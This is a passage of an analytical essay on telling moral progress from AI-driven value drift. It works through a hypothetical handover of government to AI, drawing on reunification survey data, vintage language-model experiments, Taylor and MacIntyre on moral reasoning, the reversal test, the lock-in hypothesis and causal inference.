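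Ben's odds might even rise. If his tutor warned him that such people always talk about freedom, and the grandmother does, then the tutor predicted correctly and Ben has some reason to trust it more. Nguyen warns that exposure to evidence may reinforce an echo chamber in this way. He adds that people inside one can reason carefully and still go further astray, and that some grew up there and never chose it.

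So if Ben still approves of the handover after the meeting, we learn nothing about his approval, because it would have survived however good the argument against it was. We would learn a good deal if he gave it up despite his distrust. Mira may be closer to Ben than to Anna, because her comparison with noblemen makes anyone who defends human rule look prejudiced, which gives her a reason to discount what they say.

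A judge should therefore measure distrust before exposing participants to alternative values. She could take an argument for human rule that an older campaigner and an AI system have both made, then tell half of the younger participants that it came from the campaigner and the other half that it came from the AI system. If 40% find the argument convincing when it is attributed to the AI system, but only 10% do when it is attributed to the campaigner, their reactions to meeting the campaigner will mostly reflect what they think of campaigners.

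Some distrust is deserved, such as astronomers' distrust of astrologers. The judge would have to ask whether participants can point to times when these people misled them, or have only been told that they would. She should ask the grandmother's generation the same question, since they may have learned to think that everyone who speaks for AI is paid by the companies that make it. Where the distrust has no good basis, people would need to spend time together on other things before arguments could have any effect. Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may mean rebuilding one's beliefs almost from the beginning, so a weekend would rarely be enough.

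### Running the exposure in both directions

The procedure itself is simple.

1. Measure the values of both generations, with separate questions about the facts and about how far each generation trusts the other.
2. Choose half of each generation at random to meet the other generation's values. Let the rest spend the same time with the same people on something unrelated.
3. Measure everyone's values again the next day and after about six months.

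The delay matters because chatbots have shifted people's moral judgements in a few minutes, so a change measured on the same day is weak evidence of a lasting one. The people who discussed an unrelated topic provide a baseline for how much answers change anyway.

Running it both ways, with old values presented to the young and new values to the old, gives four possible results.

| | Older people keep the old values | Older people adopt the new values |
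|---|---|---|
| **Younger people keep the new values** | Neither side heard anything decisive, or neither trusted the other. | The new values survive contact and the old ones do not, which is some evidence of progress. |
| **Younger people return to the old values** | Approval depended on not having met the alternative, which is some evidence of drift. | People follow whoever spoke to them last. |

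Suppose that after six months 10 of 100 younger people have adopted the old values, and 30 of 100 older people have adopted the new ones. The new values seem to have won, but the older participants may just have been easier to persuade or more polite. To check, the judge could put the same people through a dispute unrelated to AI, such as whether to close the town centre to cars. If 10 people in each group change sides about cars, a general readiness to change sides doesn't explain the 20 extra older people who changed sides about the handover. If 30 older people change sides about cars too, that readiness accounts for the whole difference.

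Unequal familiarity can also make the result lopsided. Mira may have heard her grandmother's views at dinner for twenty years, while her grandmother has never heard a thoughtful defence of AI government. An argument usually moves people more the first time they hear it than the hundredth time, so the judge should compare people who started with similarly little knowledge of the other side.

Even if converts move in only one direction, they may be moving because the new values are comfortable, and I don't think the procedure can rule that out. Government is tedious and full of blame, and people of any age might be glad to hear that they can stop worrying about it. The older generation might then adopt the new values for that relief, whether or not the values are better. To find out, the judge would have to go back to testing whether the converts respond to reasons.

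### Who should present the other side

The people who hold a view should prepare the case for it, because an outsider's summary can be accurate and still weak. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a useful check called the ideological Turing test, which a summary passes if people who hold the view can't tell it from one written by someone on their own side. But a summary can pass by matching what an ordinary supporter would write, and that supporter may be bad at arguing. Testing the new values requires the strongest case for the old ones, so each side should choose its best advocates.

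Each side should have several speakers, because a single charming speaker could decide the result. Participants should be able to question the speakers. The opposing side may correct factual errors but should not be able to cut arguments. In the handover case, AI systems should not write, choose or summarise the material for either side, since they would be preparing a case about their own authority. Excluding them would probably make both presentations less polished.

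The grandmother also has more to offer than arguments. Her attachment to self-rule may come from having sat on a school board that made a bad decision, answered for it and corrected it. Mira would learn more about that from a few months on a body that makes real decisions than from a speech, and she would come closer to knowing both sides in Mill's sense. The grandmother would need to spend a similar amount of time somewhere that AI systems already run well.

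### East Germans after reunification

German reunification exposed millions of people to alternatives, although nobody designed it as a test. Until 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that controlled their schools and press and accustomed them to relying on the state. Then they joined West Germany and lived under the same institutions as people who had spent the previous decades under capitalism.

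Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey to see how fast East Germans' preferences changed. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations, including unemployment, illness and old age. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state". By 2002, the gap had fallen by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. If the gap closed at a constant rate, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

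A population's values can converge just because its older members die, so the test has to check whether individuals changed their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the full sample with people who had answered in both years, and attributed about two thirds of the convergence to individuals changing their minds and one third to the changing mix of age groups.

They also tried to rule out other explanations for the original gap. East Germany was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, so its people had a material reason to like a generous state. These economic differences accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The gap was much wider among people who had spent longer under communism. It was between 21 and 49 points for people born in or before 1930, and between 3 and 11 for those born after 1975.

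Migration is harder to rule out. Around 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if this alone explained the gap, individuals' preferences shouldn't have converged afterwards, but they did. So migration isn't the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

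The constant rate did not last. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to choose the state, and those who had answered in all three years showed no significant further movement toward the West German view after 2002. Anyone judging from the results up to 2002 would have expected the old preference to die out, but much of it remained in 2017, so one follow-up may be too few.

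We can't tell from any of this which preference was better. East Germans met Western values together with mass unemployment and the end of a dictatorship, so we can't separate the effect of the values from the effect of everything else. If they had come to favour the state by getting used to one system, they may have come to favour it less by getting used to another. The exposure was also almost entirely one-way, because only the West's institutions spread to the other half of the country. West Germans did become more favourable to the state on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002, but we can't tell from the survey whether meeting East Germans contributed.

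### Language models that stop at a date

Once the grandmother's generation has died, anyone judging the handover will have only that generation's books and recordings, and can't ask its members new questions. Some researchers are trying to fill this kind of gap with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, trained only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie*. They trained theirs, Talkie, on text published before 1931.

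A language model learns to predict how a text continues, so its output depends heavily on its training text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, describe Talkie's training material as 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Nearly all of it began on paper, so software had to turn page images into text. Talkie's builders avoided the newest AI tools for this because those tools can insert modern facts into old pages. To make a conversational version, they trained the model further on questions and answers. Willison (2026), in the blog note *Introducing talkie*, reports that they extracted these from old reference works and that the cutoff date matches the current limit of US copyright.

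Builders can check the cutoff by measuring how well a model predicts text from before and after it. The usual measure is bits per byte, the average information the model would need to reproduce each byte of a text, so a lower figure means better prediction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives figures for several models.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before the cutoff | Bits per byte after | Increase |
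|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |

All four models predict later text less accurately, as they should. But a few stray pages about the Second World War in the training data would barely change the average, so a leak could go unnoticed. Levine and colleagues also measured how well Talkie predicts short descriptions of historical events from different decades, which is a more direct test of its knowledge.

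Later knowledge can reach a model in many ways. A library may date a reprint by its first edition, although the reprint has a modern introduction. Yakura and colleagues warn about operators' instructions, search tools and safety filters, as well as the training text. Users can also tell the model about the present over repeated conversations. Asking the model what it knows can't establish that it has no later knowledge. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't remove that knowledge, which can affect an answer without appearing in it.

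### The Time Machine experiment

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study how contact with an earlier outlook affects people today. They chose the belief that people used to be kinder and more honest, which psychologists call the illusion of moral decline. Surveys repeated over several decades suggest that this belief is false, because people in each period rated the morality of those around them about the same.

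The participants were 240 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 121 were randomly assigned to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from 2026. They chatted briefly with their model and then played a guessing game. The model had already completed sentences about disputed conduct, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Participants guessed whether it had called the conduct good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts at each of four sentences, with feedback, and then chatted with the model again. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

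Participants rated on a seven-point scale, before and after, how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people today minus that rating | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

The perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points among people who talked to Talkie and by 0.08 among the others. The difference of 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) is a medium-sized effect of 0.56 standard deviations. Contact with Talkie lowered people's opinion of the past, while ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

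The conversation did little to change participants' opinion of their own values. Talkie's group agreed only 0.25 points more than the other group that it had made them reconsider those values, a difference that could easily be chance. Present-day values seem to have survived, but the test was very gentle. Yakura and colleagues didn't measure participants' own moral views before and after, and they took their last measurement within minutes. Participants were also trying to guess short verdicts, so they didn't hear the strongest case for the old values. Some of the verdicts would repel most people now, such as Talkie's statement that marriages between races fail because racial differences destroy harmony. In the free conversations, people mostly asked Talkie about women, race and homosexuality, where they expected its views to differ from theirs. Yakura and colleagues accept that these subjects,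 more than the period as a whole, may have changed what people thought about kindness in the past.

They set four conditions that such an experiment has to meet before anyone can draw conclusions from it.

- *Historical grounding.* Researchers have to say which texts the model rests on and whom those texts represent. When Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls, five of eight pointed the same way. Gallup began polling only in 1935, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown what people thought in 1930.
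- *Temporal integrity.* The cutoff has to hold in everything participants use, including the instructions and filters around the model.
- *Interaction specification.* Researchers have to record what participants encountered and fix as much of it as they can beforehand, because by picking among a model's answers they could create the contrast they report. Yakura and colleagues sampled each sentence at least 25 times and gave priority to the most common verdict. But GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 samples, so they made it choose, which they didn't do with Talkie.
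- *Comparative attribution.* Ideally the two models would differ only in their cutoff, and no available pair does. Talkie is less capable and writes in an older style, and its users knew that they were talking to a model of the past. Talkie's builders have released a twin with the same design, trained on modern web text, which would make a closer comparison.

Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed. The model extrapolates from what some people wrote and others preserved, so it gives too much weight to educated and well-connected people. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can answer like a writer from a given time and place, raises the same doubt. A model of texts may not reflect how their writers thought, and a casual user who asks what Victorians thought about a social problem could be misled.

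### What such a model could keep

Mira's grandchildren could ask a model of the grandmother's generation questions that nobody thought to ask while she was alive. The model's answers also wouldn't shift as people got used to AI government, whereas the views of living witnesses do shift, as those of many East Germans did. A model could therefore preserve a version of the old values for people to consult long after the handover, though it would have to do much more to stand in for a whole generation that never met AI.

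Talkie would be a poor advocate in its present form. It struggles to stay coherent in long conversations, and it kept reasoning in circles even after the experimenters told it not to. A young person who argued with a model like that might mistake its limitations for weaknesses in the case for self-rule. She could then sincerely say that she had considered the old values and found no merit in them.

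Unlike the people of 1930, the grandmother's generation can check the model. Builders could train one on text from before AI systems wrote much of what people read, then let older people question it and mark where it gets them wrong. Yakura and colleagues propose a related check for a single person, in which builders train a model on her writings up to a certain date and compare its answers with what she wrote later. Several models would be better than one, because *Chronologic* warns that compressing many documents into a model can flatten the differences between them. A farmer and a civil servant, for example, may both want human rule for quite different reasons.

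Someone independent of the AI government would have to keep these models and a record of their original answers, so that nobody could soften them a little each year. Mira's grandchildren would still hear the case for human rule from an AI system, and if Talkie is any guide, that system would have no beliefs about it. The grandmother is better for Mill's purposes, but she is available only for a while.

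## Testing whether the change can be undone

Suppose Mira's grandchildren hear an old recording of the case for human rule and find it convincing. They may still be unable to restore human rule, because AI systems have run the country for fifty years, no human institution can overrule them, and hardly anyone alive has ever drafted a budget.

It seems safer to trust a change in values if people could go back on it. But "going back" can refer to three different things:

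- whether the new values would fade if the influence behind them stopped
- whether people who changed their minds could act on it
- whether anyone could explain a return to the old values as an improvement

Mira's grandchildren have lost the new values without gaining any power to act, so a judge has to check each of these separately.

### Whether the values would fade

The test requires removing the AI influence. A judge could pick several towns at random, replace their AI tutors and AI-written news with human tutors and human-written news for some years, and compare approval of the handover there with approval in towns that changed nothing. She should use whole towns because a resident who gives up an AI assistant still talks to neighbours who haven't, and they may sustain the resident's approval.

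The result would be hard to interpret. If approval faded, it may have depended on constant repetition, but so do some good values. Someone who gives up bacon after a film about factory farms may be eating it again months later, and this doesn't show that the film was wrong. If approval lasted, it may only have become deeply ingrained. In the Hong Kong experiment, a five-minute conversation still seemed to affect moral judgements two weeks later, and many East Germans still expected the state to provide for them long after East Germany had ceased to exist. A childhood with AI tutors could shape people's values for life, whether or not what the tutors taught was good.

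But the judge would learn how long a mistaken value might last after people removed its cause, which is worth knowing before making a permanent decision.

### Whether people could act on a change of mind

The law is the easiest part to check. The judge can read the handover act to see who could repeal it, by what majority, and whether the AI systems could refuse. As Mira's generation has written it, nobody could repeal it. Another version might lapse after ten years unless voters renewed it.

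A legal right to take back government is little use if nobody knows how to govern. Suppose 10,000 people can run courts and budgets without AI on the day of the handover, nobody trains replacements, and 4% of those who remain retire each year. About 2,900 are left after thirty years and 860 after sixty. The loss would show up in a drill where human officials ran a court or a tax office unaided for a month and auditors compared their work with the usual standard.

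People may also depend on AI government too heavily to leave it. If hospitals and power stations rely on its decisions, stopping could kill people. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord give a milder example. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because switching might cost more than it is worth. Mira's grandchildren could keep AI government for the same reason, so a judge shouldn't assume they approve of it because they keep it.

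### Whether a return would be an improvement

If the grandchildren could dismiss the AI systems, they might do it out of boredom, or because they had understood something their parents missed. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), proposes telling such cases apart by judging the step from one view to the other. The step is an improvement if we can explain it as a gain in understanding, and nobody can explain the step back that way as plausibly. Taylor thinks people despair of moral argument because they look instead for a consideration that both sides must accept and that settles the dispute, and on deep questions there may not be one.

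Taylor describes three ways to show this. In one, the new view explains difficulties that the old view's supporters had already noticed. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something moves it, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball once it has left the cannon. Galileo's successors could explain why they had failed to find an answer, since a moving object keeps moving by itself and nothing needs to push it. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of where the new physics went wrong.

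In another, the new view succeeds in a way that the old one can't explain. Scientists once sought to understand humanity's place in a meaningful order and had no particular interest in controlling nature. But their view also implied that people would never control nature very well, so the success of modern technology was a problem even for someone who didn't care about technology. Taylor sees something similar in the history of punishment. People in the eighteenth century knew that pain was bad, but many believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people stopped believing in that order, they no longer had such a weighty reason to set against the badness of pain.

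Sometimes the change plainly removes an error. For example, Joe isn't sure he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can, he knows he loves her. He trusts his new view because he knows he reached it by correcting a false assumption.

Taylor borrows the Galileo example from Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*. MacIntyre starts with people whose understanding of their own lives has collapsed, such as a man who thinks his employer values him until it fires him. For MacIntyre, such a crisis ends when the person finds a new story that explains both how he could sensibly have believed the old one and why it misled him so badly. W. Matthews Grant explains how MacIntyre applies this to whole traditions. People can rationally leave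 a tradition if it has problems by its own standards and a rival explains and overcomes those problems without being in crisis itself. They don't need a neutral standard, because they can identify the problems using the old standards and explain them using the new ones.

Mira can tell a similar story about the handover. Believers in self-rule complained about corruption for centuries. They tried term limits, auditors and ethics committees, but found fault with those too, much as the Aristotelians kept looking for something that pushed the cannonball. She would say the complaints continued because believers in self-rule expected people with their own interests to police themselves.

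Her grandmother's side should then get to give its account of going back to human rule. Suppose that after thirty years of AI government, people complain that nobody will discuss decisions with them. The AI systems respond with longer explanations and better surveys, but the complaints continue. A supporter of human rule could say this is because Mira's generation thought of government as a service, and so mistook people's wish to have a say for a wish for better service. In that case, the return to human rule would be the gain.

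Nobody can know before the handover whether such complaints will appear. Taylor concedes that if the old science and the new had debated before either had any results, neither could have won. The evidence for or against the handover would therefore improve with time, but people would meanwhile lose the skills they need to act on it. Trials in a few towns would provide some of the evidence early.

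### Sincere explanations that are wrong

A generation shaped by its tutors could sincerely explain why its values changed and still be wrong. Another of Taylor's examples shows how. Pete screams at his parents and resents his younger siblings. His parents tell a social worker that he feels cheated of his rights. Later Pete accepts this description, realises he had vaguely thought he was owed more as the eldest, and gives up the idea. Taylor presents this as moral growth.

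It probably is, but Pete's parents had described his feelings that way before he did. If they really had cheated him, and a patient social worker had talked him out of noticing, he might tell the same story with the same confidence. Taylor requires that the step remove an error, not just that the person feel it did. Mira's tutors could have taught her to approve of AI government and, in the same term, taught her the story of how her generation came to realize that AI government was right.

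One check is whether supporters of the old view had noticed the problem before anyone offered them the new view. Mira's complaint about corruption passes easily. Her comparison with noblemen does less well, because democrats could already vote their officials out and saw no such problem. One story on its own proves little, because a good writer can make almost any change of mind sound like an awakening. A judge should therefore also have a committed supporter of human rule write the opposite story, with as much time and help as Mira's side had.

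Taylor's account of women's equality suggests another check. He argues that once people could imagine respecting every human being equally, opponents of equality had to make excuses. They said they would support it if only women weren't weaker or the order of things allowed it. People could test these excuses, and some failed as soon as anyone tried equality. Mira may have a similar excuse, that people should govern themselves but are unfortunately too corrupt. If AI auditors could keep human officials honest, she would have to give up the excuse or admit that she doesn't much care about self-rule.

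Even a good explanation can be replaced by a better one. *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post by the philosopher David Corfield, recounts MacIntyre's contrast between Hamlet and Jane Austen's Emma. Emma discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position, adopts Mr Knightley's view of it, and never suspects that this view might need correcting too. Someone in Hamlet's position learns that any new understanding may also fail. MacIntyre concludes that we can claim at most to have the "best account which anyone has been able to give so far". Mira's generation could accept this about its own values, but then it would be odd to vote for a government that nobody can ever overrule.

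### The cost of a mistake

The abolition of slavery is one of the clearest cases of moral progress, and people deliberately made it hard to undo. Restoring slavery in the United States would require a constitutional amendment, which normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Most people would be glad if it were even harder. A change in fashion, such as a move to wide trousers, is easy to undo, but nobody considers it moral progress.

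Whether people could go back affects how much harm a mistake would do, but it is little evidence of whether they should go back. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the handover is a mistake, and that a mistaken handover does one unit of harm a year. If people would notice and reverse it within five years, the expected harm is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. If it would last two hundred years, the expected harm is 40 units, even though the chance of a mistake is still 20%.

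Taylor's argument, by contrast, does bear on whether the change was a mistake. It is reassuring, on this argument, if nobody could explain a return as an improvement. For example, no honest account of restoring slavery would describe it as correcting an error. Calling a change "reversible" could therefore be comforting or damning, depending on which test the writer has in mind.

Abolition and the handover would both be hard to undo. But abolition gave more people a say in correcting their society's other mistakes, whereas the handover would take that say away from everyone. Mira could reply that AI systems will correct mistakes faster than voters did. They might, but voters could do nothing about the AI systems if relying on them turned out to be a mistake.

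### Whether the earlier generation just dislikes change

Fear of irreversible mistakes can lead people to reject anything new. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they describe, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which already had much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability.

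| | Chose the service they already had | Chose the service the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Bostrom and Ord accept that the results of any single study like this could have other explanations, but they think the research as a whole suggests the bias is widespread. The grandmother's attachment to human rule could partly come from this bias.

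The reversal test is a way to check for bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we can ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is better than both a little more and a little less. Without a good explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

The test works for quantities that can vary gradually, such as the share of government decisions that AI systems make. Suppose the share is 20%, and the grandmother opposes raising it to 30%. If she would like to reduce it to 10%, she passes, since she isn't defending the status quo. If she opposes that too, she needs a reason to think 20% is about right. She may have one. For example, retraining officials could cost more than either change is worth, or the risks might grow quickly above 20%.

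Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which takes such costs and risks into account. Suppose a storm damages some data centres and will reduce the share to 10% for several years. The grandmother agrees to install extra AI systems to bring the share back to 20%. When engineers repair the data centres, it will rise to 30% unless someone removes the extra systems. If she would leave them running, she accepts the share she opposed, which suggests her original objection came from attachment to the status quo. If she would remove them, her position is consistent.

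In Bostrom and Ord's own example, poison in the water makes people less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the loss. When the poison disappears, people become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. Their example is stronger than the one about data centres, because removing some AI systems is sensible.

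The test can't settle whether the handover should happen. It concerns consequences, and the grandmother thinks people should be able to dismiss their rulers even if this makes government worse. The test also gives less definite results for large changes. Going from 99% to 100%, with no power to overrule, differs from every earlier step because people can't reverse it afterwards. The grandmother could support an increase to 30%, pass both tests, and still oppose the handover.

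### How feedback could remove the wish to go back

People could keep the legal right and the skills to undo the handover but never want to use them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines one way this could happen. AI systems learn from what people believe and repeat it to them. People then become more confident in those beliefs, and the AI systems learn from their confidence.

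In the paper's mathematical model, each person in a group estimates an unknown quantity from measurements that contain random errors. An AI system combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own evidence. People treat the AI system as an independent source, although its announcement partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence over and over.

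The outcome depends on the number of people (*n*), the weight the AI system gives each person's stated confidence (*a*), and the weight each person gives the AI system's stated confidence (*b*). Each time a belief passes from the people to the AI system and back, its weight is multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b*. With 100 people, small differences in *a* or *b* have large effects.

| Trust in each direction | Multiplier | Weight of an early belief after 10 round trips | After 50 round trips |
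|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | about 14,000 |

When the multiplier is below one, echoes die away and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. When it is above one, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the true value. They don't prove that the group ends up far from the truth, so the lasting error could be small.

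In the model, people never talk to one another or realise that they are hearing their own beliefs repeated back. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and information from sources other than people could counteract the feedback. The quantity in the model has a true value, so the model applies most naturally to factual beliefs, such as how corrupt human governments are. It applies directly to values only if there are moral truths that people can get wrong.

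The researchers also simulated the process with 100 agents, all run on a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model given all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one run, the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds.

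Real people might not behave this way. The agents were copies of one model, had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence about the topics. They may have converged because of that model's tendencies.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users of a free website had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people who used GPT-4 and rose among those who used GPT-3.5.

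The researchers also looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version was responsible. On their main measure, variety turned downward after all three switches they could examine. Other measures mostly agreed. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

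Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot might lead people to use it for different tasks without changing what they value. Even a real loss of variety could be good or bad, because people also come to agree when they discover something is true. But if the hypothesis is right, Mira's grandchildren might have every legal means of ending AI government and never hear anyone suggest it.

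### The harm of preventing change

The grandchildren would lose something even if the handover was right. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that blocking legitimate changes in people's values is itself a harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about would be authoritarian, because it would deny them a say in who they become. She also draws on Mill's argument for liberty, which is that people have often been wrong about what is good and so should protect their ability to discover further mistakes.

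Ammann worries that AI systems could block such changes without anyone intending it. Suppose a company hires by fixed criteria. A human recruiter who reads an unusual application may realise that the company needs something it had never thought to look for. An AI system that only scores applications against the criteria will reject that applicant more reliably, and the company will never learn what it missed. Likewise, an AI government told by Mira's generation to reduce waiting times and corruption could become very good at that and never detect that people had begun to miss governing themselves.

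The same argument counts against the grandmother if she wants to ban AI government forever. Later generations might come to support it for good reasons, and the ban would stop them from acting on those reasons. A handover that voters must renew every ten years would avoid both problems, as long as people kept the skills to govern. But voters could then end a good government for a bad reason.

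## Comparing with a generation raised without AI

Suppose we could watch Mira's generation grow up twice, once with AI and once without it. If they came to approve of AI government both times, AI would deserve neither blame nor credit for their approval. If they approved only when they grew up with AI, AI would be a cause of their approval. We can't run this experiment, so a judge has to estimate whether they would have approved without AI by looking at people who grew up without it.

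### What the comparison measures

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that every person *i* has two, *Y*ᵢ(1) with a treatment and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it. Here the treatment is growing up with an AI tutor, and *Y* is 1 if the person supports the handover and 0 if not. The tutor's effect on Mira is her *Y*(1) minus her *Y*(0). She had a tutor and supports the handover, so we know her *Y*(1) is 1, but we will never see her *Y*(0).

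We can estimate an average effect for large groups. In an invented example, some towns give every child an AI tutor and others don't. A survey measures young adults' support for the handover before the tutors arrive and again fifteen years later.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with AI tutors | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Towns without AI tutors | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Support rose by 10 points even in the towns where nobody had a tutor, perhaps because of a corruption scandal in the capital. If the scandal had the same effect in the other towns, the tutors account for the remaining 15 points.

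That estimate is right only under three conditions:

- The judge has specified the alternative. She can say what children in the second group had instead of AI tutors, and they all had much the same thing.
- The groups are comparable. Without any tutors, support would have risen equally in both.
- The influence doesn't spill over. One child's tutor has no effect on children in towns without tutors.

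According to the textbook, treatments with complex components can violate the first condition, and infectious diseases and social networks can violate the last. Growing up with AI is a very complex treatment, and opinions spread through social networks.

### Which childhood without AI

An effect is a comparison between two courses of action, so it is undefined until both are specified. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* illustrates this with smoking. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs a day.

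The same is true of "the effect of growing up with AI". Suppose 45% of Mira's generation support the handover. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Childhood we compare with Mira's | Support it would produce | Effect of Mira's childhood |
|---|---|---|
| The media of 2015, with recommender systems but no AI tutors or chatbots | 30% | +15 points |
| Human teachers and editors, and no recommender systems | 20% | +25 points |
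| AI used only for science, where it has cured several diseases | 50% | −5 points |

In the last world, people know AI only through its successes and might be more eager to let it govern than people who have seen their tutor make mistakes. So AI could have made Mira's generation either more or less favourable to the handover, depending on which world without AI we compare it with.

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) discusses an objection that Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman raised against studies of obesity and death. Dieting and exercise may affect lifespan differently even when they lead to the same weight. Hernán and Taubman concluded that such studies can't support meaningful claims about causes unless researchers specify how they would change people's weight. In a 2014 lecture quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*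 (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016), Hernán said that "causal questions are well-defined when interventions are well-specified".

Pearl disagrees. He defines the effect of obesity as what would happen if nature changed a person's body fat and intervened on nothing else, regardless of how people lose weight in practice. Researchers estimate the effect of smoking on cancer in this sense, even though governments can only influence smoking through policies such as cigarette taxes and advertising restrictions. Knowing that effect helps governments judge these policies.

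Pearl's reply works less well for childhoods. If we take away a child's AI tutor, something has to fill those hours, and what fills them will also shape her. Growing up without AI is therefore only partly specified, and Pearl himself notes that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall red or blue, produces a range of values instead of a single one.

Some epidemiologists also want to limit research to interventions that people could carry out. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that heat waves cause deaths even though nobody can stop a heat wave. They add that what is feasible changes over time. Doctors once had no way to lower cholesterol, for example. If they are right, a judge may compare Mira's childhood with one that nobody could arrange any more, as long as the judge describes that other childhood.

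The childhood she should describe depends on what she wants to know. To find out whether the AI tutors themselves pushed children toward AI government, she should look for children who had human tutors for the same subjects and the same number of hours. For the overall effect of AI's arrival, she needs a childhood with media closer to that of 2015. If she can't choose, she should report the table's full range, −5 to 25 points.

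### When the influence spreads

In the tutor example, children in towns without tutors have cousins in the other towns. They may also vote for the same national politicians, who have noticed that AI government is becoming popular. Suppose these influences caused 5 of the 10 points by which support rose in the towns without tutors. If no town had adopted tutors, support would have reached only 25%. The true effect of the tutors is then 45 − 25 = 20 points, so the estimate of 15 is too low.

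Spillover can also make an estimate too high. Parents in the towns without tutors might hear what children elsewhere are learning and campaign against AI government. If support there would have reached 35% without this backlash, the true effect is only 10 points. So a judge who suspects spillover can't add a few points to the estimate to be safe.

She could look for it by comparing towns that have many ties to the tutored towns with towns that have few. If support rose by 10 points in the well-connected towns and by 6 in the remote ones, some of the rise probably spread from the tutored towns. But even remote towns receive the national news, so this comparison would miss any influence that reached every town equally.

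### Who grows up without AI

Schools are probably the best source of comparable children, because they won't all adopt AI tutors in the same year. But early adopters aren't typical. Some will have rich parents or an enthusiastic head, others too few teachers, and each of these could affect what pupils think of government. The judge can reduce the problem by comparing schools that have the tutors with schools that have applied for them and are still waiting. If a ministry has fewer licences than applicants and distributes them by lottery, the comparison becomes a randomised experiment.

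The comparison lasts only until the waiting school gets its tutors. Suppose one school gets them when the children are six, and another when they are nine. By eighteen, the first group has had twelve years of AI tutoring and the second has had nine. If twelve years raise support by 20 points and every year counts equally, the groups will differ by only 5 points. The study would measure the effect of three extra years of tutoring, but the judge wants to know the effect of growing up with AI.

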